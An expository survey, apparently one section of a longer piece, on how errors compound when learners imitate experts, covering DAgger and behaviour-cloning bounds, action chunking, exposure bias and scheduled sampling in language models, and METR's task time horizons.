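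In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the demonstrations contained no examples of standing right next to an obstacle. DAgger collected such examples as soon as its own player got stuck.

DAgger's gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where less of the output fed back into the input. A classifier read each word letter by letter, using its previous guess as one of its inputs. It got 82% of letters right without that input, 83.6% when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The image of the current letter is always correct regardless of earlier guesses, and the words average only about eight letters.

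Dai and colleagues applied the same idea to turbulence by running the fluid solver from states that their emulator had reached. The solver can be run as often as necessary, whereas a human expert has to say how to steer a car without feeling it respond, which Spencer and colleagues consider impractical in many settings.

### When demonstrations are enough

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three situations for a learner that cannot query the expert again. In the easiest, the policy class contains the expert, so enough data drives ε to zero and behaviour cloning works. In the hardest, the class does not contain the expert and the demonstrations miss some states that the learner reaches, so error growth of order T²ε is unavoidable in the worst case.

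An intermediate case between these extremes has an imperfect policy class and an expert who visits every relevant state at least occasionally. Suppose gusts of wind put the expert's car on the verge in 1% of steps. If the learner's error rate averages 0.001 over the expert's states, its error rate on the verge is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The learner therefore steers back with probability at least 0.9 per step, and a mistake no longer lasts for the rest of the run.

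In general, if the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, its error rate on its own states is at most Cε. Spencer and colleagues combine this with the recovery bound to show that the extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. They also propose a family of algorithms, ALICE, that removes the factor C under further assumptions. ALICE uses a simulator to find which states the learner visits and adjusts the training loss accordingly, without needing new labels from the expert.

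They found that the benchmarks common in imitation research all fell into the first, easy category. Plain behaviour cloning did very well on them, so success on such a benchmark is weak evidence of how well a method handles compounding errors.

### Bounds that do not depend on the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that for an expert within the policy class, the loss from imitation need not grow with T at all. A simplified version of the argument treats each whole demonstration as one sample. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and is one of M candidate policies, and that the learner picks a candidate that matches the expert at every step of n demonstrations. A candidate that would disagree with the expert somewhere in a run with probability p matches all n demonstrations with probability

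(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

Summing over all M candidates gives a probability of at most δ that any policy with p above ln(M/δ)/n matches all n demonstrations. For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.0018. With 99% confidence, the learner completes at least 99.8% of its trips exactly as the expert would, whether a trip has 100 steps or 100,000.

If the total reward of a trip lies between 0 and 1, the learner loses at most 0.0018 on average. This bound depends on the cap on the total. If the reward at each step could instead range from 0 to 1, the same learner could lose as much as 0.0018T on average over T steps, so its bound would be linear in T.

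The argument does not involve T because longer demonstrations also contain more information. With n demonstrations fixed, a tenfold increase in T gives ten times as many examples for learning the same policy, so the error rate per step can fall tenfold. This requires the policy to share its parameters across steps. If there is instead a separate choice among a million candidates at each of 100 steps, M becomes a million to the power of 100, and the threshold rises from 0.0018 to 0.14.

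Random experts require a different measure of error. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is

D²(p, q) = Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))².

The squared Hellinger distance is 0 when two distributions are equal and 2 when they have no outcome in common. In the toy climate, it is 0.10 between the true distribution after a wet day, (0.8, 0.2), and the fair coin, (0.5, 0.5). For whole sequences, it rises to 0.82 after 10 days and 1.99 after 100, close to its maximum, while the forward KL keeps growing by 0.193 nats per day.

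The distance D limits how much the learner can lose, since the expected total reward under two trajectory laws differs by at most D when it lies between 0 and 1. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate Foster, Block and Misra's guarantee for a learner trained with log loss, the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

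D²(π, π̂) ≤ 2 ln(M/δ)/n,

where π and π̂ are the trajectory laws under the expert and the learner. With the numbers above, D is at most 0.061, again at any horizon. The choice of loss matters, because squared error and the simple count of wrong actions have worse horizon dependence even when the class contains the expert.

The bound is useless as a numerical guarantee for a large network. A network with a million 16-bit weights has ln M of about 11 million, so the bound guarantees D below 1 only with more than 22 million demonstrations. The bound is useful for what it implies about how regret, the expert's expected reward minus the learner's, grows with the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra tested this directly by training policies with log loss on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari game, and varying the horizon. Regret did not depend on the horizon on Walker2d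 and fell slightly with longer horizons on BeamRider.

### When no policy in the class matches the expert

Under misspecification, the error has two sources. Approximation error comes from the class, since even its best policy differs from the expert. Estimation error comes from having too little data to find that policy. A guarantee then usually has the form

error ≤ (approximation factor) × (error of the best policy in the class) + (estimation error).

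An approximation factor of 1 would mean that, with unlimited data, the learner does as well as the best policy in its class. Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by squared Hellinger distance and show that the factor for log loss grows with the horizon, T. They construct classes in which the best policy has a squared distance of at most some small value, while log loss selects a policy whose squared distance is on the order of T times that value.

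A choice between two imperfect drivers shows how this can happen. Suppose that 0.1% of trips are on ice and the driver can see this from the start. Driver A copies the expert perfectly on ordinary trips but is badly wrong on ice, with 2 nats of KL per step. Driver B is slightly wrong everywhere, by 0.001 nats per step.

| Steps | Forward KL, A | Forward KL, B | Squared Hellinger distance, A | Squared Hellinger distance, B |
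| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | at most 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | at most 0.002 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | at most 0.002 | 0.44 |

With enough data, training with log loss selects B at every horizon, because B's KL is half of A's. But A's Hellinger distance cannot exceed 0.002, since A differs from the expert on only one trip in a thousand. B's distance grows with every step toward its limit of 2, and at 1,000 steps it is more than 200 times A's.

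Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether a better algorithm could avoid this. The ρ-estimator achieves a constant factor in principle, but it requires solving a computationally impractical min-max problem. Any method that minimises a sum of per-step losses has a worst-case factor of at least order T. With plain log loss, the factor can be infinite if some policy in the class gives zero probability to an action the expert takes. Smoothing the loss and adding a new form of cross-validation reduce the factor to roughly T, but the smoothing requires the expert's action probabilities as well as its actions.

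They also study a simple class in which each action's log-probability is linear in known features, up to normalisation. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of T. With only two possible actions, though, a polynomial-time algorithm can divide the factor by any chosen constant by using more computation.

### The same training measured in KL

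Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, analyse the same kind of training but measure error by the forward KL between whole trajectories. Their approximation factor does not depend on the horizon. Up to a constant, their bound for n demonstrations is

KL(π, π̂) ≤ (1 + η) × (smallest KL in the class) + [(1 + η)²/η] × (TG + 1) ln(M/δ)/n.

Here η is any positive number, M is the number of candidate policies for a single step, and G caps the log-likelihood ratio between the expert and any candidate at each step. The bound applies when the policy shares its parameters across steps. Without sharing, M becomes TM inside the logarithm.

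The results do not conflict, because they use different measures. KL over a trajectory is exactly the sum of the expected one-step KLs, and log loss minimises this sum. Squared Hellinger distance adds up only approximately, since the sum of the one-step distances can be up to T times the distance between whole trajectories. In the Driver A example, each step on ice adds to the sum, but the distance between whole trajectories cannot exceed 2, however long the trip.

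Xu and colleagues compare the growth rates as follows, leaving out constants and the confidence level:

| Measure | Approximation factor | Estimation error, separate parameters for each step | Estimation error, shared parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | constant | T ln(TM)/n | T ln(M)/n |
| Squared Hellinger distance | T | T ln(M)/n | ln(M)/n |

The trajectory KL can grow with the horizon T even when the approximation factor is constant. Suppose even the best policy in the class has an average one-step KL of 0.001 nats on the expert's states. Its trajectory KL is then 0.001T, and with unlimited data and η = 0.1 the bound is a constant times 0.0011T. The theorem of Xu and colleagues guarantees that the learner's error stays within a constant factor of the best policy's error, which they note typically grows with the horizon.

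Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to convert their result into a guarantee about rewards. As in the linear process, the guarantee becomes vacuous once the KL reaches 2 nats, which takes 2,000 steps in this example.

They call the growth of the approximation factor in the Hellinger analysis an artefact of the measure, and prefer KL because under KL more data can reduce the term that grows. That argument is good if the goal is to predict the expert's actions, but weaker if the goal is a high total reward and that reward is bounded. Switching to KL does not change which driver log loss selects, and a passenger who knows only that the total reward lies between 0 and 1 has a much better guarantee with driver A, who can lose at most 0.001 on average.

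Linear growth of the estimation error is also a worst case. Xu and colleagues prove their lower bound for classes with separate components at each step, and extend it to shared parameters by allowing an expert who does not share them. When the model is correct and uses the same parameters at every step, the growth can disappear. For example, fitting the coefficient of the noisy linear process to n runs of T steps gives it an error variance of about 0.19/(nT). The expected forward KL over a new run is then T × 0.19/(nT) × 5.26/2 = 1/(2n), regardless of T.

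Xu and colleagues show that a guarantee cannot, in general, have an approximation factor of exactly 1 if it must hold with high probability and its estimation error must shrink as T/n. Even with unlimited data, such a guarantee can therefore get only so close to the best policy in the class. In some misspecified problems, the excess KL is at least of order T/√n with a fixed positive probability.

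### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A steering angle is continuous, so a learner is slightly wrong at almost every step, and counting wrong actions gives an error rate of 1. KL is no more useful for comparing two deterministic drivers than for comparing two deterministic emulators, and the squared Hellinger distance is 2 for any difference in angle, however small. Theorists therefore measure distances between states and between actions, as in rollout error.

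*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a result by Simchowitz and colleagues (2025). In the worst case, the squared distance between the expert's trajectories and those the learner produces when it controls the system exceeds the squared error of the learner's actions on the expert's trajectories by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon T.

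This can happen even if the car is stable by itself and the expert drives it stably. Suppose the car's sideways position x follows x′ = 0.5x + a, and the expert always chooses a = 0. The expert starts in the middle of the lane and stays there, so the demonstrations contain only x = 0. A learner whose rule is a = 0.7x + 0.0001 is wrong by only 0.0001 in every demonstrated state. When it drives, however, the position follows

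x′ = 1.2x + 0.0001,

and its error passes 1 after 42 steps. This is the geometric law for rollout error again, but here neither the car nor the expert amplifies errors. The learner's own response to x creates the instability.

A learner that assumed no response to x would succeed here but fail on some other road. Simchowitz and colleagues consider algorithms that produce smooth policies depending only on the current state, with any randomness independent of that state. They prove that for any such algorithm, there is some stable system on which errors compound exponentially. If systems that are unstable without control are also allowed, the result holds for every algorithm that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations.

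Walker2d also has continuous actions, but imitation errors there did not grow with the horizon. This is consistent with the lower bound, which means only that some hard systems exist.

### Action chunking and noisy demonstrations

With action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of, say, eight actions from the current state and executes them all before observing the state again. Suppose that only the first action in each sequence includes an erroneous 0.7x term, and that every action is also off by 0.0001. The stable dynamics halve x at each of the other seven steps, so only about 1% of the starting error is left when the policy next observes the state. The position error stays below 0.0004 indefinitely.

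Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking prevents exponential growth when the system is stable without feedback, meaning the effects of different starting states and past inputs fade exponentially. Many robot arms are stable in this sense because a fast low-level controller tracks the positions the policy outputs. The result does not apply to systems that are unstable without feedback. If the car instead followed x′ = 1.2x + a, an uncorrected error would more than quadruple during each eight-step sequence.

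For unstable systems, they instead add small random noise to the expert's actions while recording the demonstrations, so the data include the expert's responses to deviations. If the noise moves the car sideways by 0.01, the faulty rule a = 0.7x + 0.0001 is wrong by about 0.007 there, 70 times its error in the middle of the lane, and training can correct it. Like DAgger, this provides examples of recovery, but the expert records them all in advance and never has to label the learner's mistakes. The noise does not need to explore every direction, because errors can compound only in the directions it reaches.

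Experiments in simulation support both methods. In a task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations and varied how many predicted actions the arm executed before the policy received a new observation. Slightly longer sequences greatly increased the success rate. The policy received the full state, although researchers often attribute the benefit of chunking to missing state information. With 50 demonstrations, adding noise while recording them improved results further.

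On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than plain noise because its poor early policies reached states of little use for training.

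## Language models: exposure bias and errors in long outputs

A language model copies human writers much as a cloned driver copies an expert. Its actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it predicts each token of a human text from all the tokens before it. To write, it draws a token from its predicted distribution, adds it to the text and predicts again. The text so far, called the context, is the state, the choice of the next token is the transition, and a finished answer is a rollout. Training on human text is teacher forcing, and *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that it minimises the forward KL between human texts and the model's texts.

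### Where text differs from a physical state

A weather emulator replaces its state at each step, whereas a language model adds each new token to its context. Because the context only grows, it never returns to an earlier state, and there is no invariant measure over contexts for a rollout to converge to. The forward KL is still a sum of one-step terms averaged over human contexts, but those terms need not approach a constant. They may shrink if longer contexts make the next word easier to predict, or grow if the model handles long contexts badly.

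An error also stays in the model's input word for word, whereas in a stable physical system its effect gradually fades. But the user's question stays in the input too, and the model's errors don't alter it. The question can bring a drifting rollout back on course, as can the sea-surface temperatures that the climate emulator ACE receives at every step.

Most texts have no single correct continuation. Two people who finish the same story will write different endings, so the distance from one reference ending is a poor measure of quality. Researchers have instead studied the statistics of generated text, how well a model predicts when given its own output as context, and whether its answers are correct on tasks where they can be checked.

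### Scheduled sampling

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described how one early wrong word can lead to many more because of the mismatch between training and generation.

Their remedy was to vary the network's input during training. For each prediction, the network receives the true previous word with probability q, and otherwise a word from its own predictions. q starts near 1 and falls as training proceeds. They tested this on image captions, scoring each caption by its overlap with human ones.

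| Previous word in training | BLEU-4 score | CIDEr score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the true word | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled mix of true and random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Scheduled mix of true words and the network's own | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Always the network's own word | 11.2 | 49.7 |

A system trained this way won a captioning contest in 2015. The scores in the last row are poor because an untrained network produces noise, from which it can learn little. Using random words gave about a fifth of the full gain in BLEU-4 and half of that in CIDEr, so some of the benefit came from disturbing the input rather than from training on the network's own mistakes.

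Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the mismatch exposure bias and noticed a flaw in scheduled sampling. If the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", the training target for the next word is still the fifth word of the reference, so the network learns to write "walk" twice. DAgger avoids this by asking an expert what to do in the learner's own state, but nobody can supply the best next word for every half-written sentence. Weather emulators trained on their own output also keep the original targets, but emulated and true weather stay close for a few steps, whereas one missing word can make the remaining words of a reference sentence useless as targets.

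### An objective with the wrong optimum

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling trains towards the wrong distribution. His argument uses sequences of two symbols, which could be the weather on two successive days in the toy climate, where it stays the same with probability 0.8. A model given the true first day should learn this 0.8. If the model is instead given a first day that it drew itself, that day is independent of the true second day, so the best prediction is the overall share of wet days, 0.5.

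With q = 0.5 and the correct share of wet first days, the loss is lowest when the model gives unchanged weather a probability of 0.65. As q falls to zero, the optimum becomes the fair coin, which has a forward KL of 0.193 nats per day. More data cannot correct this because the objective has the wrong minimum.

Huszár suggests that, for longer texts, scheduled sampling pushes the model towards learning which words are common at each position, regardless of the words before them. Such a model recovers easily from its mistakes because it doesn't use its earlier output. This is the extreme end of the trade-off between staying close to μ and predicting each step accurately, which Liu and colleagues describe for fluids. Huszár speculates that the captioning system did well partly because its training stopped before it reached the optimum.

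He offers another explanation for poor generated text. A model trained to minimise the forward KL spreads its probability widely enough to cover everything people write. If it cannot match human writing exactly, some of that probability falls on text that nobody would write. The reverse KL penalises such text directly, but computing it requires the true probability of each generated text, which is unknown.

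Ranzato and colleagues' method, MIXER, begins with teacher forcing, then gradually lets the network continue from its own words and rewards it according to the score of the finished sentence. This training doesn't require a correct next word when the sentence already contains a mistake. The initial teacher forcing matters because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, and a network that started from random choices would almost never find a good one. MIXER did better than several other training methods on summaries, translations and captions when each network chose its most probable word at every step.

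### The drift in entropy

By 2019 the models were much larger, but teacher forcing was still the standard training method. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether generated text was as predictable as human text. They measured predictability by the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next word given the words before it. Its exponential is roughly the number of plausible next words.

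For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, this number was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on long stretches of text it generated. The number was also higher on generated text for the three other models tested, by factors between 1.2 and 1.7. Uncertainty increased as the generated text went on, whereas an accurate model's uncertainty would have stayed level.

A small forward KL does not rule out such a drift. Braverman and colleagues prove a bound on the change in entropy that grows with the square root of εT, where ε is the KL per word, and show that this bound cannot be improved in the worst case. Suppose a model of English is perfect except that before each word it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of switching permanently to random words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its forward KL is about 0.0001 nats per word, but by word 1,000 about 10% of its texts have switched. If normal text has an entropy of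 3.2 nats per word and random text 10.8, the average entropy has risen by about 0.7 nats, which doubles the effective number of next words.

Their correction fits one extra parameter that makes the model less likely to choose words that would make the next word hard to predict. In an older recurrent model, this lowered the effective number of choices for the next word in generated text by about 20.

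### Measuring accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, applied imitation theory to GPT-2. The learner was the smallest version, with 117 million parameters, and the expert, or oracle, was a GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia articles. The learner extended 20,000 Wikipedia passages from 50 tokens to up to 512 tokens each.

They let the learner write the context, and then measured how far its next-token distribution p was from the oracle's distribution o:

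total error = Σₜ E_{context∼p} KL(o(· | context), p(· | context)).

This is neither the forward nor the reverse KL between whole texts, because the contexts come from the model and the next tokens from the oracle. The difference matters even for the toy climate. Take the emulator that is correct after dry days and tosses a fair coin after wet ones:

| Measure | Past days come from | Next day comes from | Long-run rate (nats per day) |
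| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | Truth | Truth | 0.096 |
| Reverse KL | Emulator | Emulator | 0.064 |
| Arora and colleagues' measure | Emulator | Truth | 0.055 |

They compare the total error with T times the average one-step error on human contexts, and call the difference excess error. They report that total error grew near-quadratically with length and that the excess percentage grew almost linearly. They treat T times the one-step error as a lower bound, but the toy emulator's total error is 43% below it because its rollouts spend less time in the wet state, where it is inaccurate. The quadratic upper bound from imitation theory also applies only loosely, because it assumes that the loss per step is bounded, and a log-likelihood ratio is unbounded.

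The size of the excess depended on the decoding method, the rule that turns predicted probabilities into tokens. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. The other methods draw tokens at random. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely, while top-k and top-p sampling exclude the least likely ones.

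| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy search | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Top-k sampling, 100 tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Top-p sampling, 94% of probability | 49% | 22% |

For greedy search, these figures from the paper's results table conflict with one of its captions, which gives an excess of over 70%. The table's value for beam search is close to that, so either the table or the caption may be mislabelled.

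On either figure, the error grows much more slowly than the term "near-quadratic" implies. If the excess rises in proportion to length and ends at 61%, the total error grows by a factor of 2.5 as the text doubles from half its full length to its full length, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth. At 500 tokens, the worst-case bound is 500 times the linear minimum, while the measured total is less than twice it. A rollout can also have an excess of this size without running away. The linear emulator with coefficient 0.95 has a long-run excess of 95%, calculated the same way, yet its rollout settles into an invariant measure.

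Only the temperature 1 row describes an ordinary rollout of the learned distribution. Even a perfect model would produce atypical text under greedy search, because people do not always choose the most probable word. The other rows therefore mix model error with the effects of the decoding method. The oracle is also unreliable on repetitive contexts, because the human articles it was trained on contain little repetition.

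Still, the experiment confirms that one-step tests miss some of the error in generated text. Across text lengths, perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood) had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average one-step error but only 0.40 with the error per token in contexts the model had generated.

### Recovery from bad text

Three years earlier, He and colleagues had looked for the same effect and found very little. They had a transformer trained on Wikipedia continue openings from real articles and openings it had generated itself. If errors accumulate, the continuations of the generated openings should be worse, and the gap should widen as the openings get longer.

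The scores differed by about 1%, and the difference did not grow meaningfully as openings lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Openings of up to 100 tokens gave similar results. Human raters scored continuations of real openings only 0.02 to 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. They judged the quality of each continuation before seeing its opening.

He and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the true next-word distribution was known exactly, because they used one trained model as the truth and trained a smaller model on its output. By one measure of divergence, the smaller model's error was 1% to 3% higher after its own text than after true text. It was almost 90% higher after true text with the words shuffled. Severely corrupted text therefore does increase the error, but the model's ordinary mistakes were much milder than shuffling.

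The model also recovered when He and colleagues gave it a shuffled opening and let it keep writing. The shuffling harmed the later parts of its text less than the part just after the opening, because each sensible sentence the model added gave it better material to continue from.

These results are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues. He and colleagues studied openings of at most 100 tokens, and a slow drift might appear only over several hundred. They also used measures with an upper limit, whereas a few very bad predictions can dominate a KL divergence. GPT-2 was also at a disadvantage because, unlike its oracle, it had not been trained on the Wikipedia collection. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignored its context altogether would easily pass their test.

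### The exponential argument

The best-known argument about compounding in language models concerns correctness and not style. Suppose each token has a probability e of being a fatal error, independently of the others. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

For e = 0.001 and n = 1,000 this is 0.37, and for n = 10,000 it is 0.00005. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces the argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who used it to claim that models that generate one token at a time are unsuited to long outputs.

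This exponential law is the linear KL law in another form. If true answers never contain an error, and the model matches the truth except for its errors, then each token adds −ln(1 − e) nats to the forward KL. In the example, the total is about 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 nat, so the probability of a correct answer is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. In this case the KL grows linearly with length and the probability of a correct answer falls exponentially, even though no error makes another more likely.

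The algebra is right, so whether the argument holds depends on its premises, one of which is that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a model misunderstands 10% of questions and makes fatal errors at a rate of 0.01 per token on those, but none on the rest. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but 90% of its 1,000-token answers are correct instead of 37%. Whenever the error rate varies between questions in this way, applying the formula to the average rate underestimates the success rate.

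Many words have acceptable alternatives, so not every token can ruin an answer. If only one in 20 can, then n is 50 instead of 1,000, and with e = 0.001 for those tokens, the success rate is 95%.

The premise that errors are permanent has the largest effect. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a process that has two states, on track and off track. Let the model leave the track with probability e per token and return with probability r. The chance of being on track after n tokens is then

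r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)] × (1 − r − e)ⁿ.

| Chance of recovery per token, r | On track after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If the model has any chance of recovering from an error, the probability levels off above zero. This applies to a proof in which the model detects a mistake and redoes the step, but not to an answer that the user acts on immediately.

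An external checker, such as the formal proof verifier Lean, can let a model recover from errors. Suppose the checker can test each 100-token block of a 1,000-token answer, and the model may write each block up to three times. With e = 0.001, each attempt at a block fails with probability 0.095, and all three fail with probability 0.0009. The whole answer then succeeds 99% of the time and requires 10% more tokens on average.

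### The same formula as an argument for optimism

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with an overall success rate of one half is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

This gives 69 steps for p = 0.99, 693 for 0.999 and 6,931 for 0.9999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999, an increase of less than one percentage point, makes the run ten times longer. Progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

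To measure real runs, they designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. Each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models they tested were nearly perfect at the first step. Yet even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs when it had to answer without writing out its working. A constant error rate of 4.5% per turn would also reduce the share of runs without a mistake to about half.

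The error rate rose during the run, however, which could mean that long contexts are hard to process or that earlier mistakes lead to new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with made-up ones, making a chosen share of them wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model had properly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

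Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when all past answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further decline self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they were also less accurate after a faulty one. This is probably because teacher forcing trains models to produce the most plausible continuation, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a history full of mistakes.

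Self-conditioning does not change the chance of a perfect run, because its effect begins only after the first error. Suppose a model errs at 1% of steps after a clean history and at 20% once it has made a mistake. Over 100 steps, it finishes without error 37% of the time, the same as with a constant 1% error rate, but it averages about eight errors per run instead of one. Self-conditioning matters most on tasks where mistakes can be repaired, because it makes the model less reliable during recovery.

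Something similar happens outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read through annotated failures of AI agents and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures on three benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for instance, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough estimates, because it is often unclear which step of a run was wrong.

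### Reasoning and training on the model's own outputs

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and much of their training is reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct final answers. As in MIXER, but on a much larger scale, the model trains on contexts it wrote itself, including its mistakes. It can earn the reward by correcting those mistakes.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is partly because reinforcement learning may train a model to produce correct results instead of plausible continuations, and partly because the context left out the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so it handled each turn without it.

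The experiment cannot separate these reasons, but other tests partly support the second. Models without reasoning also lasted longer when Sinha and colleagues removed old turns from the context. This works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs, which is rarely true of a long document. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers helped much less. Some used up their context on checking, and others made mistakes in the checks.

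Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. The next table gives the longest sum each model could complete with at least 80% accuracy, and the constant error rate per step that would produce this result.

| Model | Steps | Implied errors per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

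Without writing out their working, even the largest models tested managed at most six steps. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. The implied error rates count only errors that survive to the final answer, so a model that makes many slips and corrects them would look the same as one that makes very few.

### Tasks measured by human working time

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

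*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported a time horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling of leading models' horizons about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities kept improving exponentially.

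If fatal errors arrived at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 50-minute horizon would complete an eight-hour task about once in 800 attempts. But each doubling of the horizon would mean that this rate had halved, so one generation's error rate does not limit how long a task later generations can complete. The growth in horizons is consistent with the formula (1 − e)ⁿ if e keeps falling, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer errors and how much from better recovery.

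Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. If errors compounded at a constant rate, a model that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute ones. Longer tasks are therefore not simply chains of more steps, although difficulty did rise steadily with the logarithm of human time outside the 2 to 30 minute range.

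A horizon at 50% success is also much longer than one at which a user could rely on the model. With a constant error rate, a 50-minute horizon at 50% would correspond to about 16 minutes at 80% and less than a minute at 99%. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

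The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 50 minutes could then be anywhere from 22 to 115 minutes. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

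Performance outside such tests can be much weaker. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

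Compounding may partly explain this gap. On a software task, a failed test can reveal an error in time to fix it. A flawed research plan produces no such signal, so the error may remain in the context and affect everything the model writes afterwards. But a model can also judge poorly from the first step, and a success rate for the whole task does not separate such failures from those caused by compounding.
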